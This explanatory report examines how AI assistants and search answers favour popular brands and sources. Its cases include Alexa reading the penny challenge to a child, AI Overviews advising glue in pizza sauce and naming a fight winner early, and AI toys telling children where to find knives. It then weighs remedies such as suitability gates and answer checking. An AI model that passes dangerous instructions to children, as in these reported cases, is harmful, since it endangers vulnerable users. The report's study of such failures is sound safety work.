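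Popular brands may sometimes deserve their advantage because they offer better products or serve more customers. The study had no independent measure of which brands were best. It also didn't compare the assistants' answers with ordinary search results, so it can't show whether assistants favour famous brands more than Google does.

The researchers ran a second experiment, with search off, to separate the effect of a brand's name from its merits. They gave four models five product pages for each of 24 questions and asked them to rank the pages. One page kept the same description while its brand and product names changed. The table shows that page's average rank, where 1 is best and 5 is worst. The middle three figures are calculated from the differences the researchers reported.

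| Names on the page | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Its real brand and real product | 3.21 |
| Its real brand, invented product | 3.35 |
| A more popular real brand, invented product | 3.41 |
| A less popular real brand, invented product | 3.46 |
| Invented brand and invented product | 3.65 |

The page gained 0.44 places when it used real brand names instead of invented ones. The difference between more popular and less popular brands was only 0.05 places and was not statistically significant. Having a recognisable name helped, but greater popularity added little or nothing. Rewriting the page to suit AI systems, without changing the facts, gained only 0.02 places.

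This suggests that the advantage of very popular brands over moderately popular ones mostly arises before the model compares pages, for example from what it learned in training or from its search queries. The experiment used product pages without live search, so it can't show which of the two matters more.

A familiar name can also count against a product. In a similar experiment by Chen and Koudas, showing brand names lowered the rate at which GPT placed the internet provider Spectrum in its top three by 33 percentage points, and raised Google Fiber's rate by 12 points. Models seem to respond to what they have learned about a brand as well as to whether they recognise it. A model whose training data about the penny challenge consisted mostly of warnings might likewise rank the challenge lower after recognising its name.

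### Popular websites and popular things

The findings about websites and brands can both be true because an assistant can cite an unpopular website that recommends a popular brand. For example, a little-known travel blog might recommend the most famous cruise company. In the answers that Monaco and colleagues could check, the brand's name appeared only on third-party pages for 36.2% of brand mentions.

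The two studies also make different comparisons. Grossman and colleagues compared AI systems with Google Search and found that the AI systems use popular websites less, but Gemini still took 28% of its sources from just 1,000 websites. Monaco's group compared popular and less popular brands within the same assistant and found that the popular brands' own websites also received more citations.

A famous thing can dominate an answer even if the search system pays no attention to popularity. Suppose an assistant reads *k* pages at random from thousands of obscure blogs about challenges, and a proportion *q* of those blogs mention a particular challenge. The probability that the assistant reads about it at least once is

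*1 − (1 − q)ᵏ*

If 30% of the blogs mention the penny challenge and the assistant reads ten pages, the probability that at least one page mentions it is 97%. For a kitchen experiment that 1% of the blogs mention, the probability is 10%. On average, the assistant would see the penny challenge on three of the ten pages, which could make it look like the standard answer even if some of those pages were warnings.

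Some evidence suggests that repetition across sources matters. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that the number of sources in which something appeared was among the more important predictors of whether answers included it. The quality score of a source's website was only weakly related to how much an answer drew on that source, but it moderately predicted which brands the answer named.

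Popularity can also matter within a single website, where comparing the popularity of different websites would not reveal its effect. *When Attention Becomes Exposure in Generative Search* (Alipour, Kargar and Zihayat, 2026) examined whose posts on X, formerly Twitter, Grok and Perplexity cited in answers about 44 blockchain organisations. People in the top ten of an outside ranking of prominence each received, on average, a share of citations 4 to 5 percentage points larger than people in the bottom half. That ranking combines engagement with a judgment of content quality, so the difference may not come from popularity alone.

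More specific requests may reduce the advantage of famous options. Without a description of the user, a tenfold increase in a brand's popularity went with 0.98 extra mentions per hundred answers. When Monaco and colleagues added a short description of the user's circumstances and budget, that figure fell to between 0.80 and 0.89, a statistically significant drop for two of the three descriptions. The descriptions also changed what the assistants searched for. In fashion and beauty, sport and travel, the assistants used a word about price in a search for 86% to 96% of answers to users who wanted to spend as little as possible, compared with 25% to 46% of answers without a description. Telling an assistant that the user is ten years old might also change its searches, but none of the descriptions in the study was of a child.

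## How a viral hazard becomes an answer

In December 2021, a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa to "tell me a challenge to do", according to XDA Developers' *Amazon Alexa's web search results told a child to play*. She didn't describe herself in the request. She and her mother, Kristin Livdahl, were indoors because of bad weather and had been copying challenges from a physical education teacher on YouTube, including lying down and rolling over while holding a shoe on one foot. The girl wanted another challenge like that.

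Alexa said it had found something on the web, cited ourcommunitynow.com, and read out the instructions for the penny challenge. The BBC reported that Livdahl shouted, "No, Alexa, no!" Her daughter said she was too smart to try it, and nobody was hurt. Livdahl posted a screenshot of the reply on Twitter on 26 December.

### A warning without its warning

The page Alexa read from was a warning, headlined "Watch Out, Parents—the Viral 'Outlet Challenge' Has Kids Doing the Unthinkable!", according to Arab News. Alexa read one sentence, which began "The challenge is simple" and explained what to do. The next sentence described the sparks as a route to instant internet fame and was followed by "(Obviously, do NOT attempt this!)". Arab News and 9to5Mac both quote this passage. The article later disappeared from the site, according to Fatherly's *Alexa Told A Kid To Stick A Penny in a Live Plug*.

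The warning was flippant, though, and it gave the method as a direct instruction to the reader. That made the sentence a good grammatical fit for a request for a challenge, and a better one than a sentence about teenagers damaging sockets would have been.

Amazon's customer service first sent Livdahl a standard reply asking for details through a link. The Jerusalem Post reports that two days after her post, Amazon emailed her to say it was working with its developers. The company then announced that it had fixed the error. It told the BBC that it had updated Alexa to prevent such recommendations, but it did not explain what it had changed.

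Journalists who tried similar requests got harmless answers. XDA Developers got a generic error message. 9to5Mac got a definition of the word "challenge" and a suggestion to try an add-on called Fortnite Challenge Roulette. PhoneArena's *Kids and the potentially lethal Penny challenge* reports that when asked about the penny challenge by name, Alexa at first had no answer, then described it as a way to save money. A volunteer had posted that answer on Alexa Answers, Amazon's service for crowdsourced replies, within hours of the story breaking. So a child who had heard of the stunt at school and asked Alexa about it would have learned nothing about the danger.

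### From the stunt to the spoken answer

Videos of the stunt spread on TikTok in January 2020, almost two years before the girl's request, though the BBC reported the gap as about a year. TikTok later blocked the hashtag #outletchallenge, and many of the videos disappeared. If that had happened in the first few days, the stunt might have stayed obscure. By December 2021 the block didn't affect Alexa's answer, because the answer came from a news site.

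Coverage then multiplied the pages about the stunt. Peter Ostroskey, the Massachusetts state fire marshal, wrote to the state's fire departments on 21 January 2020, and TIME's *The Concern-Sparking Outlet Challenge Is Another Ill-Advised Challenge* (2020) appeared the next day. Know Your Meme's *Penny Challenge* compares two YouTube videos posted on 23 January. One, a compilation of the stunt, had more than 267,000 views after nearly two years. The other, a warning to parents from the television programme Inside Edition, had more than 1.6 million, about six times as many. YouTube had restricted the compilation to adults, which probably reduced its views. On Twitter, the hashtag trended because so many fire departments were posting warnings, according to Creative Collaboration's *Amazon Alexa gives 10-year-old a shockingly inappropriate challenge* (2021).

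Many of the warnings repeated the method. Ostroskey (2020) explained it in one sentence in *Viral Teen Video Resulting in Fire Incidents*. Maryland's fire marshal used almost the same sentence in a warning, although the state had no reported incidents, and the fire marshal of the National Institutes of Health republished that warning in *Maryland State Fire Marshal Issues Warning About New Social Media Challenge*. Officials were still doing this in 2025, when the State of Connecticut's *Connecticut Fire Officials Warn Against TikTok Challenge Which Can Result In Fire* included the method for a stunt with school laptops. An assistant that extracted one sentence from any of these pages could make the same mistake as Alexa.

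Warnings that left out the method would have removed that risk. The Welsh Government's *Family guide to viral online harmful challenges and hoaxes* goes further and advises people not to name a harmful challenge, because a warning can make others curious enough to search for it. But if no reliable page uses the name, the data void remains. A page that names the stunt and explains the danger without giving the steps largely avoids both problems.

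The girl's request matched these pages through the word "challenge". She meant a physical game, but on social media the word often means a stunt that people film and dare others to copy. Asking her whether she wanted something active or a quiz would have helped to separate the two meanings. Amazon could also have prepared a list of safe games for such requests. Alexa had an optional mode for children, but XDA Developers pointed out that it still included plenty of third-party content that Amazon might not have checked.

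Amazon has not disclosed which signals led Alexa to choose this page, so the role of popularity is an inference. TechRadar's *Alexa told a child to try a dangerous stunt* names Bing as the source of the result, but when XDA Developers searched Bing for the same question, other articles and videos ranked highest. Bing's results may have changed after the story made the news, or Alexa may have applied its own ranking. PhoneArena found a similar mismatch in Google's assistant, which took its instructions for tying a tie from a page outside the first ten or so results of a typed Google search.

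The stunt's popularity probably mattered, because it is why so many pages about it existed. The popularity of the page itself is a much weaker explanation for why Alexa chose it. PhoneArena found that Our Community Now consisted largely of stories copied from other sites, including one of PhoneArena's own. If Alexa had picked the page by popularity, TIME would have been a likelier choice. The wording of the sentence could explain the selection at least as well as the page's popularity does. Either way, a check on whether the activity was safe for a child would have rejected the passage.

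Alexa then cut the passage off before the warning. If it had read two more sentences, the girl would have heard the warning, but also that the sparks could make her famous. It would have been safer not to use the page at all, given its headline and warning.

Amazon had already heard complaints about selective quotation in November 2020, when the British MP Andrew Percy objected to Alexa's answers about Jews, the Holocaust and Israel. The Jerusalem Post reports that in one video, Alexa answered a question about the Elders of Zion, an antisemitic forgery, by stating the forgery's claims as fact and citing palwatch.org. That site belongs to Palestinian Media Watch, an Israeli group that collects such claims to condemn them. No viral trend was involved, so quoting a page out of context can reverse its meaning even when popularity plays no part.

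Finally, Alexa spoke the instruction to a child. On a screen, she would probably have seen the headline addressed to parents. Through the speaker, the only context she heard was the name of a website, and she couldn't tell from that why the article had been written. Every automatic safeguard had failed by then, so her safety depended on her own judgment and on her mother, who was within earshot.

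### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, soon after Google introduced AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, one advised mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the advice to an 11-year-old Reddit comment that recommended Elmer's school glue for its "unique flavor".

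The comment was a joke, and the AI Overview repeated it as advice. Unlike the article about the penny challenge, the comment contained no warning that the AI Overview could have left out. In *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the mistakes, Google attributed the glue answer to "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums".

The Reddit comment about putting glue on pizza had only 8 upvotes, according to 80 Level's *People Are Baffled by Google's AI Unhinged Pizza Advice*, so its popularity explains little about why Google's system chose it. The same article suggests that Reddit's overall popularity was to blame, since many people add the site's name to their searches. That could have helped Reddit pages rank well, but it doesn't explain why the system used this comment instead of a serious one. A data void is also unlikely, because there is plenty of sensible advice about pizza. The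 best explanation is that the system mistook a joke for serious advice, and a check on whether people can eat glue would have caught the mistake.

Google did use the term "data void" for another answer from the same week, one that recommended eating rocks. Hardly anyone had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before, and few pages treated the question seriously. A geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject, and the AI Overview linked to it.

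Attention played a larger part in what happened next. In June 2024, *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) described a report by The Verge that an AI Overview was still recommending the same amount of glue. This time the question was how much glue to add to pizza, and the source was a Business Insider article about the original mistake. Before May, few people would have had reason to write about this, which left a data void. A month later, journalists had filled it with plenty of coverage, much of it repeating the advice in order to mock it.

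Fortune's reporters could not reproduce the answer because their searches about pizza, cheese and glue produced no AI Overview. Katie Notopoulos, who had made and eaten a glue pizza for Business Insider, wrote there in *Google AI Overviews had the last laugh this year* (2025) that the feature had improved a lot and that she now used it all the time. This is only one reporter's experience, but it is a reason not to treat the 2024 mistakes as typical of the current system.

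### A winner before the fight

On 19 December 2025, Grossman and colleagues were collecting Google's answers to trending searches, including "who won jake paul or anthony joshua", about a boxing match scheduled for that night. The AI Overview named Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account claimed that Paul had won. Joshua knocked Paul out in the sixth round a few hours later, as reported in Netflix's *Anthony Joshua Defeats Jake Paul by Sixth-Round Knockout* (2025).

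A data void explains this case best. No true report of the result could exist yet, so any page that matched the words "who won" had to be a prediction, a joke or a lie. The void mattered because the fight was popular enough to make the question a trending search. But the researchers did not report how many people had seen or liked the Facebook post, so there is no evidence that the post's own popularity led Google to use it. The immediate error was misreading satire, but a lie meant to be believed would have had the same effect.

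Google could have prevented the error without recognising the joke, by comparing the time of the fight with the time of the search. Requiring a second source for the result would also have worked here. The problem was foreseeable because false results had also circulated before Paul's fight with Mike Tyson in November 2024, which Paul won on points. PolitiFact found Facebook posts announcing a knockout in that fight, one from the day before and another from about eight hours before it began.

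The boxing answer is a single example. Google rarely shows AI Overviews for new trending searches, and Grossman's group suggests this may be a deliberate precaution against misinformation about unfolding events.

### Tests of current assistants and toys

No one seems to have published a test that involved asking current assistants for a challenge many times and counting the dangerous replies. The checks on Alexa after its fix were informal. TechRadar, for example, asked Alexa for a challenge in several different ways on one day and got no dangerous replies.

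A few safe answers cannot rule out an occasional dangerous one. If a proportion *r* of replies are dangerous and each reply is independent, the probability of getting *n* safe replies in a row is

*(1 − r)ⁿ*

An assistant that gave a dangerous reply one time in 20 would have a 36% chance of passing a test of 20 requests. A tester would need about 3,000 safe replies in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. The tester would also have to vary the wording of the requests, since a small change can bring up different sources.

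The closest evidence comes from AI toys, which are dolls, robots and stuffed animals with a built-in chatbot. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tested three of them, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, using accounts for children aged 6 to 13. Researchers asked prepared questions and played freely with the toys. They rated 27% of the toys' outputs as unsuitable for children, for reasons including risky advice, unsafe role play, self-harm and drugs.

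This figure covers all the outputs in the assessment, including answers to questions about sensitive subjects, and combines dangerous advice with other faults, so it is not the rate for an ordinary request such as "give me a challenge". Simple requests such as "tell me a joke" generally worked adequately when a toy understood the speaker. The girl's request to Alexa was closer to these, though a bad challenge does more harm than a bad joke.

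Common Sense Media also surveyed parents. Only 4% of those whose children used AI toys reported that a toy had said something inappropriate, and another 33% were unsure. The organisation concluded that the actual rate was much higher than parents reported. Parents certainly miss some conversations, but the 4% is a share of families, so it isn't directly comparable with the share of outputs, some of which were responses to questions designed to find problems.

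The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, has tested AI toys two years running. For *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), it tested four and found that some would tell a child where to find matches or knives. One was a teddy bear called Kumma, which ran on an OpenAI model. OpenAI suspended the bear's maker after the findings came out, according to Michigan Public (2025).

*AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (Daily Voice, 2026) describes the group's 2026 tests of seven toys. Two, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, told researchers where to find dangerous items. The panda listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so testing each question in a fresh conversation could miss some failures.

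Two of the seven toys had a problem, but the tests don't measure how often a child would encounter it. They also don't show that popularity influenced the answers. Advice on finding knives need not come from a viral trend, and a chatbot can produce it from model memory without searching the web. The tests do show that selling a chatbot as a children's product doesn't ensure that its answers are suitable for children.

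On health questions, Grossman and colleagues cite a Guardian article about dangerously inaccurate AI Overviews. Such examples show that these answers reach the public, but not how common they are. In 2024, Google reported content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. Violations include potentially harmful or obscene content, so the figure leaves out wrong answers that don't break a policy. Because Google counted unique queries, a bad answer to a common question counts once, however many people see it.

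### Injuries from viral challenges

There is no reliable count of injuries from the penny challenge. The Washington Examiner reported at least two incidents in Massachusetts whose participants faced charges of attempted arson. *TikTok's 'Outlet Challenge' Is Latest Social Media Nightmare for School Leaders* (Klein, 2020) described three pupils who tried it at a middle school in Salem, New Hampshire. A British fire officer warned that people could lose fingers, hands or arms, but the warning described a risk rather than an actual injury.

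Other stunts have done more documented harm. St. Louis Children's Hospital reports serious injuries and deaths among people riding on folding tables towed by vehicles, and at least three hospitalisations from a challenge involving overdoses of an allergy medicine. Nationwide Children's Hospital (2026) reviewed research on social media challenges and found that many had caused injuries and deaths. Without knowing how many people attempt each stunt, nobody can calculate the risk of an attempt, or how many of the injured would have done something similar anyway.

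Lists of challenges are also an unreliable guide to what children are doing. St. Louis Children's Hospital lists a "door-kicking challenge" as an example of real harm. User Mag's *Local news has invented another fake TikTok challenge* argues that no such challenge exists on TikTok, and that police and news stations spread the idea. Teenagers may still have kicked in doors without it being a TikTok trend. Media Manipulation Casebook's *Slap a Teacher* documents another supposed challenge, a hoax that media coverage turned into a panic.

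A hoax challenge can still put an assistant's users at risk. Warnings about it describe the stunt even if nobody has attempted it, and a user's request for a challenge can match those warnings. An assistant that read out the description without the warning could give a child the idea of trying the stunt.

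## Ranking for suitability as well as popularity

A check on suitability would have rejected both the penny challenge and the glue in the pizza sauce. Designers can add one by including suitability in each candidate's score, or by removing unsuitable candidates before ranking the rest.

### Weighted sum or gate

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a number that reflects its importance and adds the results. Suppose an assistant rates activities from 0 to 1 on relevance, popularity and suitability for a ten-year-old, and uses

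*score = 0.4 × relevance + 0.4 × popularity + 0.2 × suitability*

Gating removes every activity with suitability below a threshold, here 0.8, and ranks the rest by the first two terms alone. The table applies both methods to "give me a challenge".

| Activity | Relevance | Popularity | Suitability | Weighted sum | Score after the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penny stunt | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.78 | removed |
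| Rolling over with a shoe on one foot | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Building a bridge from dry spaghetti | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The weighted sum picks the stunt, because its fame makes up for its danger. The gate picks the shoe game.

A larger weight for suitability can also change the result. If that weight is 0.3 and the other two are 0.35 each, the shoe game wins by 0.705 to 0.695. But a stunt with a relevance of 1.0 would score 0.73 and win again. If the designer kept raising the weight, small differences in suitability would start to outweigh large differences in relevance, even among safe activities.

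The gate still uses popularity to choose among the activities that pass. Ignoring it would waste useful information, since a safe game that many children play is probably fun. In the simulation by Nematzadeh and colleagues, simulated users found the best items when they made about 40% of their choices by popularity.

### When the gate makes mistakes

A gate depends on a classifier to estimate suitability. The false-positive rate is the share of suitable pages that the gate removes, and the false-negative rate is the share of unsuitable pages that it lets through. Raising the suitability threshold usually lowers the false-negative rate and raises the false-positive rate.

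Suppose 1,000 pages match the request and 50 of them are unsuitable. Ten of those 50 describe viral stunts and are more popular than anything else on the list. The error rates in the table are invented.

| | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate | 10% | 2% |
| False-positive rate | 4% | 20% |
| Unsuitable pages let through | 5 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Suitable pages removed | 38 of 950 | 190 of 950 |
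| Chance that at least one viral stunt gets through | 65% | 18% |

After the lenient gate, only 5 of the remaining 917 pages are unsuitable, or about one in 180. However, an assistant that ranks by popularity doesn't pick a page at random. If any of the ten stunts gets through, it goes straight to the top, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. (This assumes that the classifier's errors are independent. In practice, it would probably miss several similar pages together or none of them.)

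One remedy is for people to check the pages that pass the gate, starting with the most popular. Reviewers can't read everything, and a mistake on a popular page reaches the most users.

Removing suitable pages is called over-blocking, and it is the most common objection to filters. How much it matters depends on the request. Even the strict gate leaves 760 suitable pages for "give me a challenge", and the child would not notice that the other 190 are missing. Over-blocking does much more harm when a parent asks whether a child who got a shock from the penny challenge needs a doctor. Few pages answer that question, and a crude classifier might remove all of them for mentioning the stunt. The gate therefore has to evaluate each page against the request.

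### Google's rater guidelines

Under the 11 September 2025 version of Google's *General Guidelines*, human raters judging page quality must first check whether a page has a harmful purpose or could cause harm. If so, they must give it the lowest quality rating. They rate all other pages on how well each achieves its purpose.

The separate "Needs Met" rating, which depends on the query, has five levels from "Fully Meets" to "Fails to Meet". A harmful result must get the lowest level if the person clearly wasn't looking for such content. An untrustworthy page can't get the second-highest level, "Highly Meets", however closely it matches the query. A useless result gets "Fails to Meet" even if the page is excellent. Under these rules, instructions for the penny stunt should get "Fails to Meet" for the query "give me a challenge", because the person didn't ask for something dangerous.

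The handbook sets stricter standards for "Your Money or Your Life" topics, which could significantly affect people's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. To recognise one, raters can consider whether a careful person would consult an expert or be content to ask a friend. The handbook treats the category as a spectrum and illustrates it with two viral challenges. A post about the Tide Pod challenge, in which people bit into capsules of laundry detergent, clearly belongs because the challenge caused deaths. A post about a hot sauce challenge may or may not belong, since the challenge is unlikely to cause significant harm.

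Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* reported that the September 2025 version revised the definitions of these topics. Google called the update minor.

Google decides what the handbook counts as harmful. The handbook tells raters to apply the cultural standards of the place they represent instead of their own opinions, but people in the same place can still disagree. Some parents would object to the hot sauce challenge, for example. People are likely to disagree more about the handbook's instruction to give the lowest rating to harmful claims that lack reasonable evidence, especially claims that could erode confidence in public institutions. A gate that covers only physical danger would avoid most of these political disputes.

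### From ratings to rankings

Google uses ratings to train systems that rank other pages, but a rating does not change the ranking of the page that received it. Trial slides from the U.S. Department of Justice list several of these systems, including a version of RankEmbed and two machine-learning systems, RankBrain and DeepRank, that Google fine-tuned on rating data.

For example, raters might fail a few hundred results that offered dangerous stunts to people who asked for games. A model trained on those ratings could learn to give lower scores to similar pages that no rater had seen.

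The handbook's cutoff for dangerous pages may become just one part of a weighted sum when Google ranks results. According to U.S. Department of Justice notes of a call with Google engineers, Google combines its signals into a single score that determines a page's rank, and other components can then reorder the selected results. The trial documents don't show whether a page that raters would consider dangerous is held to a fixed threshold or just given a lower score.

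John Mueller, who works on search at Google, wrote in May 2026 that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking". Search Engine Roundtable replied that they are still a guide to the pages Google wants to rank. Both can be true, because the guidelines describe the results Google wants, not how its software produces them.

### Google's changes to AI Overviews

After the glue and rock answers of May 2024, Google announced more than a dozen technical changes to AI Overviews. It said it had

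- improved its detection of nonsensical queries that should not get an AI Overview
- limited the use of satire and humour
- limited user-generated content, such as forum posts, in answers that could give misleading advice
- restricted AI Overviews for queries where they had not proved helpful
- further refined when they appear for health questions.

Google also said it aimed not to show AI answers for hard news. Several of these changes screen the query, and if it looks risky, Google shows only its ordinary results. Google gave no figures for how much each change helped.

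Later evidence on these changes is mixed. AI Overviews rarely appear for trending searches, but the one that named the wrong boxer in December 2025 shows that some satire still reached them.

Health questions still often get AI Overviews. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, found them for 84% of 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. The answers were relevant 97% of the time, but only 11% contained medical safeguards. Some of the questions may not have needed safeguards, so the other 89% of answers were not necessarily unsafe, but a test of relevance alone would not detect missing safeguards. When Google also showed a featured snippet, an extract from a single web page, it was inconsistent with the AI Overview in 33% of cases.

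Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, tested harder health questions. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians wrote a marking scheme for each question. AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. On average, the overviews earned 54.2% of the points available for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. They did much better on emergencies, advising people to seek care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases.

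For 2,065 of the AI Overviews, the marking scheme listed at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those answers contained one. That is 13% of all the AI Overviews in the study, and the true share could be higher because the marking schemes for the others listed no such claims. GPT-4.1 marked the answers, and its marks matched physicians' marks slightly more closely than the physicians' marks matched one another. But the questions were longer than ordinary searches, and the physicians had designed the marking schemes for chatbot answers, which tend to be longer than AI Overviews.

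Accuracy is much higher on questions with one short answer. The Miami Herald describes a test that the company Oumi ran for the New York Times, using 4,326 searches from a standard set of factual questions. AI Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google moved to a newer model. But the share of correct answers that the linked sources could not confirm rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The share of all answers that were both correct and verifiable therefore fell from about 54% to 40%. Google said the study had "serious holes".

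These audits show that the current restrictions let through many incomplete or potentially harmful health answers. They cannot show what the 2024 changes achieved, because none of them compared AI Overviews before and after those changes.

### Telling a warning from an instruction

Stance detection classifies a text as supporting something, opposing it or doing neither. It could stop warnings about a stunt from counting as recommendations.

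Identifying a post's stance is harder than spotting negative words. In *SemEval-2016 Task 6*, a contest organised by Saif Mohammad and colleagues, 19 teams built programs to identify the stance of tweets on subjects such as atheism and climate change. The best entry scored 67.8 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed opinions and false detections. The programs had particular trouble with tweets that expressed an opinion about something other than the given subject. For example, a post that mocks parents for panicking about a stunt may not show whether its writer thinks the stunt is a good idea. Language models have improved enormously since 2016, but a post like that can be ambiguous even to a person.

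A detector that separates warnings from promotions can help correct a popularity count even if it makes mistakes. Suppose 700 posts warn against a stunt and 300 promote it, and the detector classifies 80% of each kind correctly. It will count 620 warnings and 380 promotions, so it will still be clear that most of the attention is hostile. It would be much less reliable for deciding whether to read out a single passage, because it would be wrong one time in five.

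After the DecorMyEyes affair, Google worried about pushing pages on politicians or controversial ideas far down the search results. Limiting the correction to physically dangerous activities would mostly avoid that problem.

Stance detection alone would not have stopped Alexa's answer. The article about the penny challenge opposed the stunt, so a detector that judged the whole page would have approved it, even though the sentence Alexa read out was an instruction. A safer system would also check the selected passage itself and reject it if it explains how to perform a dangerous act, even if the rest of the page is a warning.

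### Weighting sources by reliability

An assistant that reads several pages can give more weight to sources that are usually right. If each source says either yes or no to a claim, and a source is right with probability *r*, its vote should have the weight

*weight = ln(r / (1 − r))*

Suppose a hospital is right 95% of the time and each blog is right 60% of the time. The hospital's vote has a weight of 2.94 and each blog's has a weight of 0.41. If the hospital says a stunt is dangerous, its vote outweighs the votes of seven blogs that call the stunt harmless, but not eight.

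The formula assumes that the sources make their mistakes independently. If eight blogs copied the same video, they should count as one source. This matters because the models Schuster and colleagues tested could stop favoring a more credible source when a less credible one was repeated.

The same formula gives a weight of zero to a source that is right half the time. An assistant that assumes every unfamiliar website is right half the time will ignore new and obscure ones, however good they are. This is the main reason to worry that reliability weighting favours established institutions.

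AI systems already concentrate attention on a few news publishers. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Favor Major News Outlets* describes an analysis of 75,550 AI Overviews by the company SE Ranking. Only about a fifth cited any news source, and ten publishers received nearly 80% of the mentions. Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms*, reports that visits to news sites from AI tools are much more concentrated on a few publishers than visits from search or social media. Reliability weighting could explain this concentration, but so could a preference for popular publishers.

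Google's handbook limits the advantage of institutions by distinguishing experience from expertise. People who have had trouble sleeping in late pregnancy can give good advice on arranging pillows, but advice about sleeping pills should come from experts. The handbook also requires the lowest rating for harmfully misleading information from any source, including official ones. An assistant could likewise require expertise only when a mistake would be dangerous.

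Studies disagree on whether AI Overviews use more reliable sources than ordinary search. According to Agnoli and colleagues, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found that the websites AI Overviews cited for non-medical queries were more credible than those on the first page of results. For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found that the pages AI Overviews cited scored slightly lower than ordinary results on four of six criteria. AI Overviews cited more commercial health publishers, such as WebMD and Healthline, while ordinary results included more academic health systems and government services. To measure credibility, Xu's group rated whole websites, while Agnoli's rated individual pages.

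Answers with better sources were not reliably better. Agnoli's group scored the sources on two checklists for health websites, and those scores had correlations of 0.10 and −0.05 with the accuracy and completeness of the answers. AI Overviews that cited nothing did about as well as those with citations. This may be because Google's model answers largely from what it learned in training, in which case reweighting its sources would change little. The researchers could not test this because they did not compare the same model with and without retrieved pages.

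Even a perfectly reliable source can contain an unsuitable passage, as the fire marshals' warnings about the penny challenge did.

### Curated sources and settings for children

A curated collection contains only pages that somebody has approved. This works well for open-ended requests, because a few hundred checked games could keep a child busy for months, but the approved pages may not answer unusual questions. An assistant for children could use the collection for requests such as "give me a challenge" and, for everything else, use only pages that pass a strict suitability check.

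Age settings only help if the assistant knows it is talking to a child, and a family may share one speaker. When the assistant can't tell, it can suggest something safe for any age. An adult loses very little from this when the request is so vague.

Some of Google's rating tasks include a "Not-for-Everyone" label for content that might be inappropriate in places such as schools. But the label is for unpleasant or uncomfortable material, so it may not apply to a cheerful video of a dangerous stunt.

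The best-known measurement of over-blocking in filters for young people comes from *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (Caroline Richardson, Paul Resnick and colleagues, 2002), which tested filters of the kind that schools and libraries used. At the least restrictive settings, the filters blocked 87% of pornographic sites and 1.4% of health sites. At the most restrictive settings, they blocked 91% of pornographic sites, only four percentage points more, and 24% of health sites, about 17 times as many.

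Those products are more than twenty years old, and modern classifiers can consider much more context. The study is still a good reason to measure both kinds of error before choosing a stricter setting, since the extra protection may be small.

### Checking the finished answer

An assistant can also check its answer just before giving it. This can catch errors from any earlier step, including a warning that lost its context or a claim that came from the model's memory.

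Many checkers test whether the cited pages support each statement. Agnoli's group used one of these, Oumi's HallOumi, to examine AI Overviews. They tested its accuracy by comparing its results on 100 statements with the judgments of human coders. The figures in the table are calculated from the totals they reported.

| | HallOumi: supported | HallOumi: not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Human coders: supported | 51 | 16 |
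| Human coders: not supported | 3 | 30 |

If an assistant deleted every statement that HallOumi rejected, it would lose 16 of the 67 supported statements (24%) and keep 3 of the 33 unsupported ones (9%). The sample is small, but these rates show that over-blocking affects checks on answers as well as filters on pages.

In the full study, HallOumi classified 47.1% of the statements it could check as supported by a cited page. Correcting for its errors raised the estimate to 56.7%, with an uncertainty range of 45.3% to 68.6%. Google had said in 2024 that it designed AI Overviews to show only information backed up by top web results. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave. A check against those pages before publication could have removed that instruction.

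But Alexa's answer would have passed the same check, because the cited page did contain the instruction. So would the glue advice, which was in the Reddit comment. Agnoli's group found no relationship between how well the sources supported an AI Overview and how accurate and complete it was. A suitability check has to consider what could happen if the person asking followed the advice.

The checker also has to look for what is missing. Of the accuracy points that AI Overviews lost, 89% were for leaving something out and 11% were for stating something wrong. A checker that only deletes bad sentences would not fix those omissions. It could also make an answer more dangerous by deleting a warning that the cited pages didn't include.

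### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking counts votes in a way that favors content with support from groups that usually disagree, so a large group can't push something to the top alone.

Suppose 1,000 teenagers and 100 parents vote on two videos, a stunt and a kitchen experiment. The stunt is approved by 90% of the teenagers and 5% of the parents, while the experiment is approved by 60% of the teenagers and 80% of the parents. If every vote counts equally, the stunt wins by 82% to 62%. A simple bridging score multiplies the two groups' approval rates, which puts the experiment first with 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, compared with 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for the stunt.

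The largest working example is Community Notes, which lets volunteers on X write corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. It works out people's viewpoints from their past ratings, using a formula of this kind:

*predicted rating = average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)*

The last term accounts for people liking notes that fit their own views. The helpfulness term measures the approval that remains, and X shows a note publicly only if that term is high enough.

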